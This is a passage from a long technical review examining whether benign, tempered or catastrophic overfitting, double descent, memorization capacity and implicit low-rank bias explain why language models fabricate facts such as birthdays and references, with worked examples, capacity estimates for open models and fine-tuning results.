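The theorem assumes that the data vary independently along each direction. This assumption fails even for extremely wide networks that behave almost like linear models, and Bartlett and colleagues left deep networks as an open problem. The theorem also covers only solutions that minimize the Euclidean norm, whereas Adam tends to minimize a different norm. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) extends the analysis to other norms and finds that whether overfitting is benign can depend heavily on whether the data are Gaussian.

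### Tempered overfitting

Real networks often do worse than this. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies training methods by how test error changes as training data grows. In benign overfitting, the error approaches the lowest possible value. In tempered overfitting, it settles above that. In catastrophic overfitting, it grows without limit or, for classification, becomes as bad as random guessing.

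They derived all three cases for kernel regression, which is a linear model on a long, often infinite list of features fixed in advance. If the variance of the i-th feature shrinks as i^(−α), with α above 1, the error of the exact fit tends to ασ², where σ² is the variance of the noise. This error includes the noise in the test answers, so the lowest possible error is σ² and the excess is (α − 1)σ². For the Laplace kernel, a common choice, the excess is σ² divided by the dimension of the input, or a tenth of the noise variance in ten dimensions. For the Gaussian kernel, the feature variances shrink faster than any power of i, and overfitting is catastrophic. The derivation uses approximations from statistical physics, but simulations matched it closely.

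Mallinar and colleagues then trained an image-recognition network to tell animals from vehicles after randomly flipping some of the training labels. The network fitted the flipped labels, and its error on correctly labeled test images did not go away as they added training data. In their classification experiments, each extra percentage point of flipped labels eventually added about one percentage point of test error. A network that exactly fitted slightly noisy labels failed to learn the correct answer even when it was the same for every input.

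The standard example of tempered overfitting is the nearest-neighbor rule, which gives each new input the answer of the most similar training example. If 10% of the training labels are wrong, about 10% of new inputs get a wrong label from their neighbor, no matter how much training data there is. In benign overfitting, a stored error has almost no effect on other inputs.

If overfitting is benign, a stored birthday barely changes the prediction for anyone else. A nearest-neighbor model, whose overfitting is tempered, would give a new person the birthday of the most similar person in the training data, with complete confidence. Tempered overfitting could therefore produce confident fabrications that benign overfitting would not. The experiments used small image datasets and artificial data, so they do not show how much stored facts affect a language model's other predictions.

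### Why error peaks at the threshold

The double-descent peak has an exact formula in a simple case. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, studied the minimum-norm solution when all features vary equally and independently. Let γ be the number of weights divided by the number of examples, and r² the squared length of the true weights. For large datasets, the excess error is

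σ² · γ/(1 − γ) if γ < 1

r² · (1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) if γ > 1

The table shows the result for σ² = 1 and r² = 4.

| Weights per example (γ) | Error from noise | Error from lost signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 0.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| No limit | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Noise causes the peak in test error. When the number of weights equals the number of examples, usually only one exact fit exists, so a preference for simple fits has no effect. That fit often needs huge weights. If the training data vary in some direction on a scale of only 0.01, for example, the model needs a weight of 100 there to fit an error of size 1. Its prediction for a new example that varies more in that direction can then be very wrong. With more weights than examples, many exact fits exist, and the one with the smallest weights spreads the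 noise over many features.

In this case the model has all the relevant features at every size, so there is no first descent. The second descent is not benign, because a huge model ends up with an error of 4, the same as a model that predicts zero for everything. Hastie and colleagues also studied a case in which the features are many noisy measurements of a few underlying quantities. In that case, the error can keep falling as the model grows, which is closer to what researchers see in neural networks.

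Regularization can remove the peak. Ridge regression minimizes the squared training error plus λ times the squared length of the weights (λ here is the strength of the penalty, not a variance). In the direction with scale 0.01, a penalty with λ = 1 reduces the weight produced by an error of size 1 from 100 to about 0.01. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) proved in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* that, with the best λ and features that vary equally in all directions, extra data never increases the expected error, and they proved a similar result for larger models. Tuned penalties also removed the peak in experiments with convolutional networks, a common type of image model. However, they also constructed a dataset on which extra data can increase the error even with the best ridge penalty.

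Early stopping works similarly, because gradient descent is slow in directions where the data barely vary. With a scale of 0.01 and a step size of 1, each step closes a ten-thousandth of the remaining gap, so after 100 steps the weight is about 1 instead of 100. Mallinar and colleagues found that image networks came close to benign behavior when training stopped at the best moment, even when many labels were wrong.

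Double descent can also occur during training. In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) trained three networks on an image dataset in which 30% of the labels were wrong. The largest network learned only the correctly labeled images in its first 100 passes over the data. It then began to fit the wrong labels, and its test loss rose until about the 7,000th pass, after which it fell again. The two smaller networks eventually fitted the wrong labels about as well but showed no second descent, so an exact fit alone does not produce one.

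Kubo and colleagues also found that mislabeled and correctly labeled images of the same class produced increasingly different internal signals, especially in the later layers. The network seems to come to store exceptions separately. They call the final state benign overfitting, but they did not test whether the error would approach its lowest possible value with more data.

### One signal spread over five features

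The minimum-norm solution spreads out a real pattern just as it spreads out noise. *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* (Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2019) explains this with aliasing, a signal-processing term for when different signals look identical at the measured points.

Suppose a model has to learn a function of x from ten samples, at x = 0, 0.1, ..., 0.9. Its 50 Fourier features are waves that complete 0, 1, ..., 49 full cycles between x = 0 and x = 1. The true function is the constant 1, which is the wave with zero cycles. The waves with 10, 20, 30 and 40 cycles complete a whole number of cycles between each sample and the next, so they also equal 1 at every sample.

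These five features are therefore indistinguishable in the data. If the other 45 coefficients are zero, any coefficients for these five that add up to 1 fit the samples exactly. The true answer gives the constant a coefficient of 1 and the other waves 0, so its squared length is 1. The minimum-norm solution gives each of the five a coefficient of 1/5, so its squared length is only 5 × (1/5)² = 1/5.

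This solution loses four fifths of the true signal and adds four false waves. It predicts 1 at every sample, but at x = 0.02, a fifth of the way to the next sample, the five waves cancel out and it predicts 0. Halfway between samples it predicts 0.2. The lost signal contributes (4/5)² = 0.64 to the average squared error and the false waves contribute 4 × (1/5)² = 0.16, for a total of 0.8. Predicting zero everywhere would give an error of 1.

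The same spreading reduces the harm from noise. If the samples contain only noise with variance σ², fitting them with ten features gives an average squared error of σ², while fitting them with all 50 gives σ²/5. The minimum-norm solution shrinks signal and noise in the training answers by the same factor.

To keep the signal and shrink the noise, the model has to favor the right features before it sees any data. Multiplying the constant feature by 10 lets it have the same effect with a smaller coefficient. The true signal then keeps 100/104 of its strength, or about 96%, and each false wave gets less than 1%. Scaling up the 10-cycle wave instead makes that wave dominate, and the model still fits every sample exactly.

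Something similar could happen with references. Suppose that in the training data, one author writes only about marketing and publishes in only one journal, and nobody else writes about marketing or publishes there. The author's name and the topic are then aliases, so each gets half the credit for the journal. If the author later writes about chemistry, the name alone still gives the marketing journal half its usual score. That is a plausible error based on a connection that the data never established. But the connection is also weakened, so aliasing by itself predicts a hedged answer instead of a confident one.

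Ranade and Sahai (2026), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, show how much exact fitting can weaken a pattern that all the training examples share. In their linear model, each training example has a shared part with squared length γ and an individual part with squared length d that is unrelated to the others. After the model fits n examples exactly, it gives a new example a fraction n/(n + d/γ) of the correct shared answer. The shared-feature example in the previous section is the special case d = γ = 1, which gives n/(n + 1).

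With γ = 100 and d = 50,000, this fraction is about 1% after five examples and half after 500. At 500 examples the test error is about 0.25, compared with 1 for predicting zero. A different combination of the same kind of training examples reaches that error with about 15 examples, but it overshoots the correct answers on the training data. Exact fitting can therefore make a model need more examples before it extends a shared answer to new cases. This counts against the idea that an exact fit by itself makes plausible filler confident.

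### What the theorems leave open about unseen facts

For a model, a stranger's birthday is like label noise, except that the birthday is true and someone may ask for it again. If the weak directions can store the birthday, the model can reproduce it when the same name comes up, with little effect on other predictions. Benign overfitting therefore explains how a model could store a huge number of arbitrary facts and still learn general rules.

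Benign overfitting does not help a model with a birthday it never saw. The lowest possible error in the definition is the lowest anyone could reach from the available information. For an unseen birthday, that is the error of a blind guess, so a model can meet the definition and still get almost all unseen birthdays wrong.

In the shared-feature example, storing facts makes no difference to predictions about new people. Each person's unique weight has to supply whatever the shared weight s leaves out, so the exact fit uses the s that minimizes s² plus the sum of (answer − s)² over the people in the training data. Ridge regression with only the shared weight and a penalty of 1 minimizes the same quantity. The ridge model does not store individual answers or fit the data exactly, but its predictions for new people are the same as the exact fit's. Muthukumar and colleagues describe the general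 version, in which a ridge penalty acts like a set of extra features, one per training example, that are useful during training and absent afterward.

Plausible filler therefore doesn't require an exact fit, at least in this model. The filler comes from the shared weight, which is the same in the penalized model. This is a problem for the proposed explanation if it treats overparameterization as the cause of fabrication.

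Both theories also concern average error. Suppose a model correctly answers the 96% of test questions whose answers follow a rule or are stored in the model. The other 4% are about arbitrary facts it never saw. If it gets all of those wrong, its average error is still only 4%. A smaller model might apply the rules less well, so making it larger could lower its average error without correcting any of its answers about unseen facts.

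The theorems describe average performance on new examples from the same source as the training data. People who ask a chatbot for papers on an obscure topic may ask for rare facts far more often than such facts occur in text. Finally, the models in these theories must output a number or a label and cannot abstain, so neither theory can explain why one language model declines to give a reference and another invents one.

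### Why rare cases require memorization

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that preventing models from storing arbitrary details would make them less accurate, because real data have a long tail of rare cases. A photo collection, for example, might contain thousands of pictures of sparrows and a single picture of some unusual bird.

A case that appears only once in the training data may be so rare that it will practically never come up again, so memorizing it is useless. Or it may make up about one in n of all cases, where n is the number of training examples, and so be likely to come up again before long. Training provides no way to distinguish the two, so a model can benefit from memorizing the useful cases only if it memorizes the useless ones too. It also has to memorize some wrong labels, because there is no second example to check the label against.

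Feldman's memorization score for an example is the probability that a model gives the correct label when the example is in its training data, minus the probability when it is not. For a birthday that a model recalls perfectly but would otherwise have to guess, the score is 1 − 1/365, or about 0.997. A sum such as 48 + 17 would score near zero in a model that has learned to add.

The theorem, in its simplest form, puts a price on refusing to memorize:

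expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ · (expected number of one-off examples the model gets wrong)

Here τ is roughly the chance that a particular case comes up next, given that it appeared exactly once in training. Feldman's numerical example has 50,000 possible cases, 50,000 training examples and ten equally common labels. Each case's frequency is proportional to 1 divided by its rank (Zipf's law), as is roughly true of words. About 17% of the training examples are cases that appear only once, and τ is about 0.47/n. A model that does not memorize these one-time examples gets their labels right a tenth of the time by guessing, so the extra error is about 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9, or 7 percentage points.

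The best possible learner still has an error of about 15% in this example. Roughly 17% of new draws from a Zipf distribution of this size are cases that never appeared in training, and a guess among ten labels is wrong nine times out of ten. Memorization removes the errors on cases the model saw once, but not on cases it never saw. If the labels were birthdays instead, the model would get almost all of the unseen cases wrong.

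The argument assumes that a substantial share of labels cannot be predicted from other examples. This assumption is questionable for photos, where an unusual bird still looks like a bird, but it is true by definition for arbitrary facts.

Feldman also points to models trained with differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one training example can affect the result. In one comparison, private training reduced accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photos of house numbers. Private training also adds randomness, so the lack of memorization may not explain the whole difference. The 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* cites later experiments on images and text that support the theory.

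*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022), which tested the theory on language tasks, mentions an earlier study that used it to explain hallucinations in machine translation. The earlier study assumed, without testing, that the theory held for translation.

*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorized details may also help with new combinations. A model that has memorized two rare things separately might handle an input that contains both. This works if a rule determines how the parts fit together. No rule determines which authors, title and page numbers belong to the same paper, so the same ability could combine real parts into a fabricated reference.

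### The missing experiment

A limited search found no study that measured fabrication as models crossed the interpolation threshold, though some studies compare models of different sizes. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) estimated average hallucination rates of 7% to 12% for 11 models in 30 languages, and the smaller of two Qwen-2.5 models had a significantly higher rate than the larger one. This comparison does not show whether either model could fit its training data exactly, so it cannot separate the effect of the threshold from other advantages of a larger model.

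Researchers could test this directly by training models of increasing size on invented biographies, with little regularization, and then asking for the birthdays of people who were not in them. If language models behave like linear models, their scores for these people should vary most near the interpolation threshold. Confident fabrications would then be most common there and less common in larger models. Even the largest models should still fabricate birthdays when their answers are sampled, unless they learn to abstain.

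## Whether language models have more capacity than data

The first premise of the proposed explanation is that a language model has more than enough capacity to fit its training facts exactly. This is easy to check for a linear model, because one with more weights than examples can usually fit them all. By the same count, language models fall short, because they have fewer parameters than training tokens. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, has 379 billion parameters and learned from 15.1 trillion tokens in pretraining, its main training stage, or about 40 tokens per parameter.

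But tokens of text, unlike equations in a linear model, differ in how much capacity they take to fit. The token after "the United States of" takes almost none, since patterns from the rest of the text predict it, while a stranger's birthday takes 8.5 bits. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, also warn that the number of parameters may be a poor measure of a nonlinear model's complexity. A fairer test compares the number of bits in the training text that general patterns cannot predict with the number of bits the model can store.

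### Measuring capacity with random strings

A model can repeat its training text without having memorized it. If the text is a sum, for example, the model may have worked out the answer. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training transformers on random tokens, which follow no pattern.

They drew each token from 2,048 equally likely ones, so a token holds 11 bits and a sequence of 64 tokens holds 704. If the trained model gives the correct token a probability of ½, someone who has the model needs only one more bit to identify that token, so the model has stored the other 10. Over the whole dataset,

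bits stored = Σ (11 + log₂ p(correct token))

The models had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters and trained for a million steps. They memorized small datasets completely. On larger ones the number of stored bits leveled off, and Morris and colleagues took this plateau as the model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million parameters leveled off at about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 sequences. Capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits each. Using 32-bit numbers for the parameters instead of 16-bit ones raised average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. These figures are lower bounds, because gradient descent may not find the parameters that store the most.

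Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment on web text with duplicates removed. To avoid counting general knowledge of English as memorization, they counted only the bits a model saved in encoding the text compared with a reference model trained on far more text. As the dataset grew, this count rose until the model reached capacity, then fell as the model learned general patterns in place of details of individual passages.

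Double descent appeared at the same point. Loss on new text rose as the information in the training data approached the model's capacity, and fell quickly once the information exceeded that capacity. The model stays the same size while the data grow, so the improvement comes when the model can't fit all the data exactly. Morris and colleagues mention one theory that this happens because a model without room for every passage has to share information between passages. If that is right, limited capacity could make a model rely on what similar cases have in common, even without a preference for simple solutions.

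A model that is too small for its data can still fit some passages exactly. A model with 20 million parameters, trained on more data than it had the capacity to memorize, reproduced a whole Japanese sequence from a single token. The passages it memorized best mostly contained rare tokens.

### Why other estimates are lower

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured about 2 bits per parameter using invented biographies. Each biography gives a person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work, and uses one of two pronouns. There are 67,200 possible dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 fields and 263 employers, so apart from the name, a biography holds

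log₂(67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263 × 2) ≈ 47.6 bits

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) gives the same figure. The place of work adds no information because the employer determines it. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters could store about 42 million of these biographies.

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) found a capacity of only 0.785 bits per parameter. Its models had about 5,600 to 20,700 parameters and had to learn a random label for each random input of four tokens.

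| Study | What the model had to store | Training conditions | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Every token of random strings | A million steps | 3.6 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts in invented biographies | 1,000 exposures to each fact | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts in invented biographies | 100 exposures to each fact | 1 |
| Song and Ye | One random label per input | Strong weight decay and dropout | 0.785 |

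The estimates differ partly because the studies count different things. Morris and colleagues count every token in a string. The other two studies treat the name or the input as a cue and count only what the model associates with it. Allen-Zhu and Li also varied the wording of the biographies, so their figure covers knowledge a model can use to answer questions, not exact text.

The studies also trained their models differently. Song and Ye used weight decay and dropout, which both work against storing individual examples, while Allen-Zhu and Li turned dropout off. Song and Ye also trained for at most about 95,000 steps. The studies differ in too many ways to tell how much each difference contributes. For facts such as birthdays, 2 bits is probably the most relevant estimate, and 3.6 is on the high side.

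The estimate of 2 bits per parameter may be too high for facts on the web. When Allen-Zhu and Li added seven tokens of junk for every useful one, models stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge from facts that appeared 100 times in training.

### The arithmetic for four open models

The largest K2-Horizon model can store about 171 GB at 3.6 bits per parameter (379 billion × 3.6 / 8 bytes). Its pretraining text takes up about 60 TB at roughly 4 bytes per token, or about 350 times the model's capacity. The table adds a smaller K2-Horizon model and the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

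| Model | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Capacity | Text | Capacity per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon 375B | 379 billion | 15.1 trillion | 171 GB | 60 TB | 0.09 bits |
| K2-Horizon 32B | 35 billion | 22 trillion | 16 GB | 88 TB | 0.006 bits |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | 720 GB | 132 TB | 0.17 bits |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 32 trillion | 128 GB | 128 TB | 0.03 bits |

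All of these except K2-Horizon 32B are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The table counts all the parameters, because those not used for a given token still store information. Li (2026) found in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that the total number of parameters in such models predicted their factual recall better than the number used per token. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, splitting a model into 32 experts reduced its capacity by a factor of only 1.3.

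File sizes exaggerate the gap because text compresses well, so the last column is more informative. The largest K2-Horizon model has a capacity of 0.09 bits per token, which is enough to store one arbitrary birthday every 94 tokens, but only if general patterns predicted everything else in the text, down to each choice of synonym. If those patterns left one bit per token unexplained, the text would hold 1.9 TB of information, 11 times the model's capacity. The K2-Horizon developers generated about 10 trillion tokens of the pretraining text synthetically, and these may contain a lot of repeated information. Even without them, the remaining text would hold nearly four times as much information as the model can store, again at one bit per token.

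A model also needs enough training passes to memorize its data. In Song and Ye's experiments, the number of passes needed grew exponentially with the share of the model's capacity that the dataset would fill. Their fitted formula gives about 37 passes for a dataset that fills a tenth of the capacity, and about 3,100 for one that fills half. These numbers come from tiny, heavily regularized models and will not carry over to large ones. But developers typically train on most pretraining text only once or a few times, so a model might not fit it exactly even with enough capacity.

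### Room for facts

The premise is about facts, though, which take much less capacity to store than text. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which a model with 7 billion parameters could store at 2 bits per parameter. At the same rate, the largest K2-Horizon model could store 16 billion of the invented biographies, about two for every person alive. A limit on total capacity alone therefore does not explain why a large model has not stored a particular person's birthday.

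However, training does not reserve that capacity for facts. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft et al., 2026) studies what a model learns when many tasks compete for limited capacity. In its simplified setting, a feature's value is the frequency of its task times how much of the task it explains, and the model keeps only the most valuable features. A feature that fully explains a task making up 1% of the data has a value of 0.01. It ranks below a feature that explains 5% of a task making up half of the data, which has a value of 0.025. Small models failed at rare tasks that they were capable of learning, and training ten times longer did not help.

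Huang and colleagues also added new tasks to the training text of language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the rare, complex tasks.

Larger models also recall more facts. Li wrote 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity and found that accuracy rose with the logarithm of the parameter count across 93 open models. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name the field and one real work of a researcher with 10 to 50 citations. A limit on storage would produce this pattern, but the results do not prove that storage is the cause. A model can store a fact and fail to retrieve it, and larger models may learn more from each exposure.

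### Why scaling studies show no peak

Jeffares and van der Schaar point out that studies of how a language model's loss changes with its size generally do not show double descent. They suggest that regularization may be the reason, including the implicit kind from early stopping and gradient descent.

The peak may also be missing because these studies never reach the interpolation threshold, as the capacity figures suggest. If general patterns left one bit per token unexplained, a model would need about 4.2 trillion parameters to store the 15.1 trillion tokens that the largest K2-Horizon model was trained on. Both reasons could apply, so the missing peak is only weak evidence that language models lack the capacity for an exact fit.

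Double descent is easier to study on small datasets. *Double Descent as a Lens for Sample Efficiency* (2025) compared two kinds of language model on a very small Shakespeare dataset. The main experiments in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (Cheng and Spiegel, 2026) use small image networks, and the paper describes the effect as still poorly understood in modern deep learning.

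### Where an exact fit is possible

After pretraining, developers often fine-tune a model, or train it further on a smaller, more specialized dataset. Suppose the dataset has 10,000 examples of 200 tokens each. Even if every token were chosen at random from a vocabulary of 250,000, at about 18 bits each, the dataset would hold only 36 million bits. That is about 0.14% of the capacity of a model with 7 billion parameters. Pretraining has already used some of that capacity, but several passes over such a small dataset could plausibly produce an exact fit. The experiment in which Llama 2 7B learned default answers to unfamiliar questions also used fine-tuning, so the first premise is more plausible there than in pretraining.

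Some fine-tuning datasets are large, however. The K2-Horizon developers fine-tuned their 7B model, which has 9 billion parameters in total, on 250 billion tokens. The model therefore had 0.13 bits of capacity per token, not much more than the largest model had in pretraining.

An exact fit is also possible when pretraining repeats the same text many times. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, trained models on collections of 100 million tokens, repeated 4 to 48 times and mixed with general web text. As repetition increased, loss on new text from the same source fell and then rose.

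Larger models did best with fewer repeats. On a collection of mathematical and scientific text, a model with 50 million parameters did better with 16 repeats than with 8. A model with 520 million parameters had a lower cross-entropy loss with 8 repeats than with 16 in all twelve comparisons, by about 0.5. We would expect this from the capacity figures. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the smaller model has capacity for 1.8 bits per token in the collection, while the larger one has capacity for almost 19, more than ordinary text requires.

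The overfitting in these experiments was not benign. On a collection of legal text, repeating the data as many times as worked best for an 80-million-parameter model gave a 520-million-parameter model a loss about 2.5 higher than it had with its own best number of repeats. The larger model typically assigned the correct next token about a twelfth as much probability, leaving more for wrong tokens. Confident fabrications could arise this way, but Wang and Kanamori measured loss, not false statements.

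Spare capacity does not always lead to memorization. Some of Song and Ye's models had enough capacity to memorize every training example in modular division, but they learned the rule without memorizing the examples first. Arbitrary facts have no such rule for a model to learn instead.

### Which fabrications the theory could cover

The theory of exact fits could apply to a model fine-tuned for many passes on a company's staff directory. Its answer to a question about an employee who is not in the directory depends on which exact fit training reached. The theory could also apply to errors near heavily repeated text, such as when a model lists a famous paper's authors for a less famous paper.

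Implicit regularization, as a preference among exact fits, cannot explain what a model produces in place of details it never fitted. Most of the fabricated references in the citation studies probably involve such details. Fabrications are most common for obscure and recent papers, whose details may appear only a few times, or not at all, among trillions of training tokens.

A preference for simple solutions could still affect imperfect fits, as in the ridge-regression version of the shared-feature example. The proposed explanation could therefore hold without its first premise. However, theorems about exact fits do not cover imperfect ones, so the explanation would need evidence about the fits that pretraining reaches.

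## Low-rank solutions and invented associations

Exact fits are most plausible when developers fine-tune a model on a small dataset, and the most direct derivation of how implicit regularization leads to false claims concerns this case. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked why a model that has just learned that Raul lives in Paris can correctly infer that he speaks French, but may also claim, with no good reason, that he codes in Java. They argue that the same bias toward low-rank tables produces both answers.

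They call this behavior out-of-context reasoning. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) credits the term to a 2023 paper by Berglund and colleagues, who used it to describe a model recalling facts from training that are not in its prompt. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on new facts can also increase errors about facts a model already knew. The argument here, however, is only about the newly introduced people.

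### Everyone has a city, some have a language

Suppose the training data describe 80 people, four in each of 20 cities, and each city has its own language. The data give everyone's city but the language of only one person per city. The model is therefore trained on the languages of 20 "taught" people and has to supply the languages of the other 60, the "untaught" people. The test is whether it gives each untaught person the language of the taught person from the same city.

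Each prompt consists of a person, a relation ("lives in" or "speaks") and an end marker, and the model chooses among the 20 cities and 20 languages. It has a single attention layer, the part of a transformer that lets one position collect information from earlier tokens. Two matrices, the key and query matrices, determine how much it takes from each token. The value matrix turns what it takes into a list of numbers, and the output matrix turns that list into a change in the model's internal signal. In this small model, the change directly sets the scores of the answers. If the person and the relation get equal attention, the score of an answer is

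score(answer) = W(answer, person) + W(answer, relation), with W = W_O W_Vᵀ

W_O is the output matrix and W_V is the value matrix. Their product W is a table with a row for each answer and a column for each person and each relation. After training, the column for "speaks" raises the scores of all the languages together, so the choice of language depends on the person's column.

Huang and colleagues compared two versions of this model. The factorized model trains W_O and W_V separately, as ordinary transformers do, while the combined model trains the table W directly. If the list of numbers between the two matrices is long enough, both versions can represent the same tables, so any difference in their answers about untaught people must come from training.

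### Why separate training minimizes the nuclear norm

As their weights grow under cross-entropy, both models move toward the maximum-margin solution, the smallest weights that give every training answer a margin of at least 1. In the combined model, the weights are the entries of W, so training minimizes

½‖W‖_F²

where the Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In the factorized model, the weights are the entries of two matrices, so training minimizes

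½(‖W_O‖_F² + ‖W_V‖_F²)

We can see what this second quantity does to the product by using single numbers. Suppose we want two numbers a and b whose product is 9. The quantity is ½(9 + 9) = 9 for 3 × 3, and ½(1 + 81) = 41 for 1 × 9. In general, ½(a² + b²) is at least ab, and the two are equal when a = b. So for a product σ ≥ 0, the smallest possible value of the quantity is σ.

The same holds for matrices. Any matrix is a sum of patterns, whose strengths are its singular values σ₁, σ₂, .... The pair of factors with the smallest penalty gives each pattern a strength of √σ in both factors. Its penalty is therefore σ₁ + σ₂ + ..., which is the nuclear norm of the product. Huang and colleagues prove that no other pair has a smaller penalty.

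The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squared singular values, σ₁² + σ₂² + ⋯. A table with one pattern of strength √2 has the same Frobenius norm as a table with two patterns of strength 1, but its nuclear norm is smaller (about 1.41 instead of 2). Training the factors separately therefore favors tables that reuse a few patterns, while training the product directly does not.

### How a small nuclear norm fills the gap

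Because all the cities play the same role, the problem reduces to a small table for one city. Each entry is how much higher the right answer scores than other answers of the same kind in a person's column.

| | Taught person | Untaught person 1 | Untaught person 2 | Untaught person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Language | 1 | g | g | g |

The training data require the five known entries to be at least 1, but they put no such requirement on g. The two norms of this table are

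Frobenius norm = √(5 + 3g²)

nuclear norm = √(5 + 3g² + 2√3 · |1 − g|)

| Value of g | Frobenius norm | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.24 | 2.91 |
| 0.58 | 2.45 | 2.73 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 2.83 |

The Frobenius norm is smallest at g = 0, because any other value adds to the sum of squares without helping to fit the training data. The nuclear norm is smallest at g = 1/√3, about 0.58. Filling the gaps with a weaker copy of the row above makes the two rows more alike, so one pattern accounts for more of the table. With one taught and one untaught person, the nuclear norm would be smallest at g = 1, a full copy.

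In Razin and Cohen's table, by contrast, minimizing the nuclear norm set the unknown entry to 0. One of their known entries was 0, so the known rows and columns had no common pattern to copy. Whether minimizing the nuclear norm fills a gap with a noncommittal value or a definite claim depends on the known entries around it.

The value matrix holds a vector for each person, the output matrix holds one for each answer, and a score is larger when the two vectors point the same way. To fit the taught Parisian with short vectors, the vectors for Paris and French both point roughly toward that person's vector. An untaught Parisian's vector has to point toward Paris, so it also points toward French. Huang and colleagues found this arrangement when they solved a version with 12 people and three cities. The vectors for "lives in" and "speaks" pointed in opposite directions, at right angles to all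 the people's vectors, which separated the city answers from the language answers.

### The theorem and its conditions

Let m_train be the number of taught people in each group and m_test the number of untaught people. The theorem gives the margin of the untaught person's expected language when the smallest margin in training is 1:

- in the factorized solution, the margin over every other answer is at least min(√(m_train/m_test), 1)
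- in the combined solution, the margin over every other language is exactly 0

With one taught and three untaught people, the first margin is about 0.58. Only the ratio matters, so 100 taught and 300 untaught people give the same result.

The combined model gives each of the 20 languages a probability of about 5%, so it can produce only a sampled fabrication. In the factorized model, when the weights have grown until the training margin is 10, the untaught margin is 5.8 and the expected language gets about 94% of the probability. A preference for simple fits could therefore lead to a confident fabrication. The effect weakens when few people are taught. With one taught person for every hundred untaught ones, a training margin of 10 leaves an untaught margin of 1, and the expected language gets only about 12%, though unlimited training would eventually push even that toward 100%.

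The theorem assumes that the attention weights are fixed. Huang and colleagues also proved that the combined model fails when it learns its attention weights from a symmetric start, with its loss on untaught languages never falling below log 20, or about 3.0. They left the same problem open for the factorized model. For that model, existing theory guarantees only that training approaches a direction meeting the first-order conditions for a minimum, which might not be the minimum itself. The formula also requires an assumption about the form of the solution.

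The true effect could be stronger than the formula predicts, because in several matrix-completion experiments, training favored low rank more strongly than minimizing the nuclear norm does. Setting g = 1 gives the table above its lowest possible rank, and would extend the association at full strength.

In an experiment with this setup (80 people, 20 groups and one taught person per group), both models reached zero training loss, but only the factorized model reached zero loss on the untaught languages. The combined model's weights between untaught people and languages were zero. In a variant with three taught people per group, a factorized model that passed only four numbers from its first matrix to its second still supplied the missing languages.

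The experiment does not fully isolate the implicit preference. The theorem covers plain gradient descent, but Huang and colleagues report using AdamW, a version of Adam designed for weight decay, which shrinks the weights at every step. Any weight decay on W_O and W_V would itself push toward a small nuclear norm, for the reason given above.

### Fine-tuning five language models

Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned five language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on statements about 100 fictitious people in five groups of 20. Everyone in a group shared a fact, such as being born in Brazil, and an "implication", such as coding in Assembly. The training data included the fact for all 20 people in each group but the implication for only four.

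One of the five sets of statements paired cities with the languages people really speak there, such as Paris with French. A second shuffled the same cities and languages, so that people in Paris spoke Mandarin. The other three paired countries with programming languages, professions with disliked colors, and sports with music.

For each untaught person, the researchers ranked ten candidate answers by the model's probabilities and recorded the rank of the answer that fitted the rule, counting the top rank as 0. The table shows the mean rank over three runs.

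| Model | City and real language | City and shuffled language | Country and programming language | Profession and color | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

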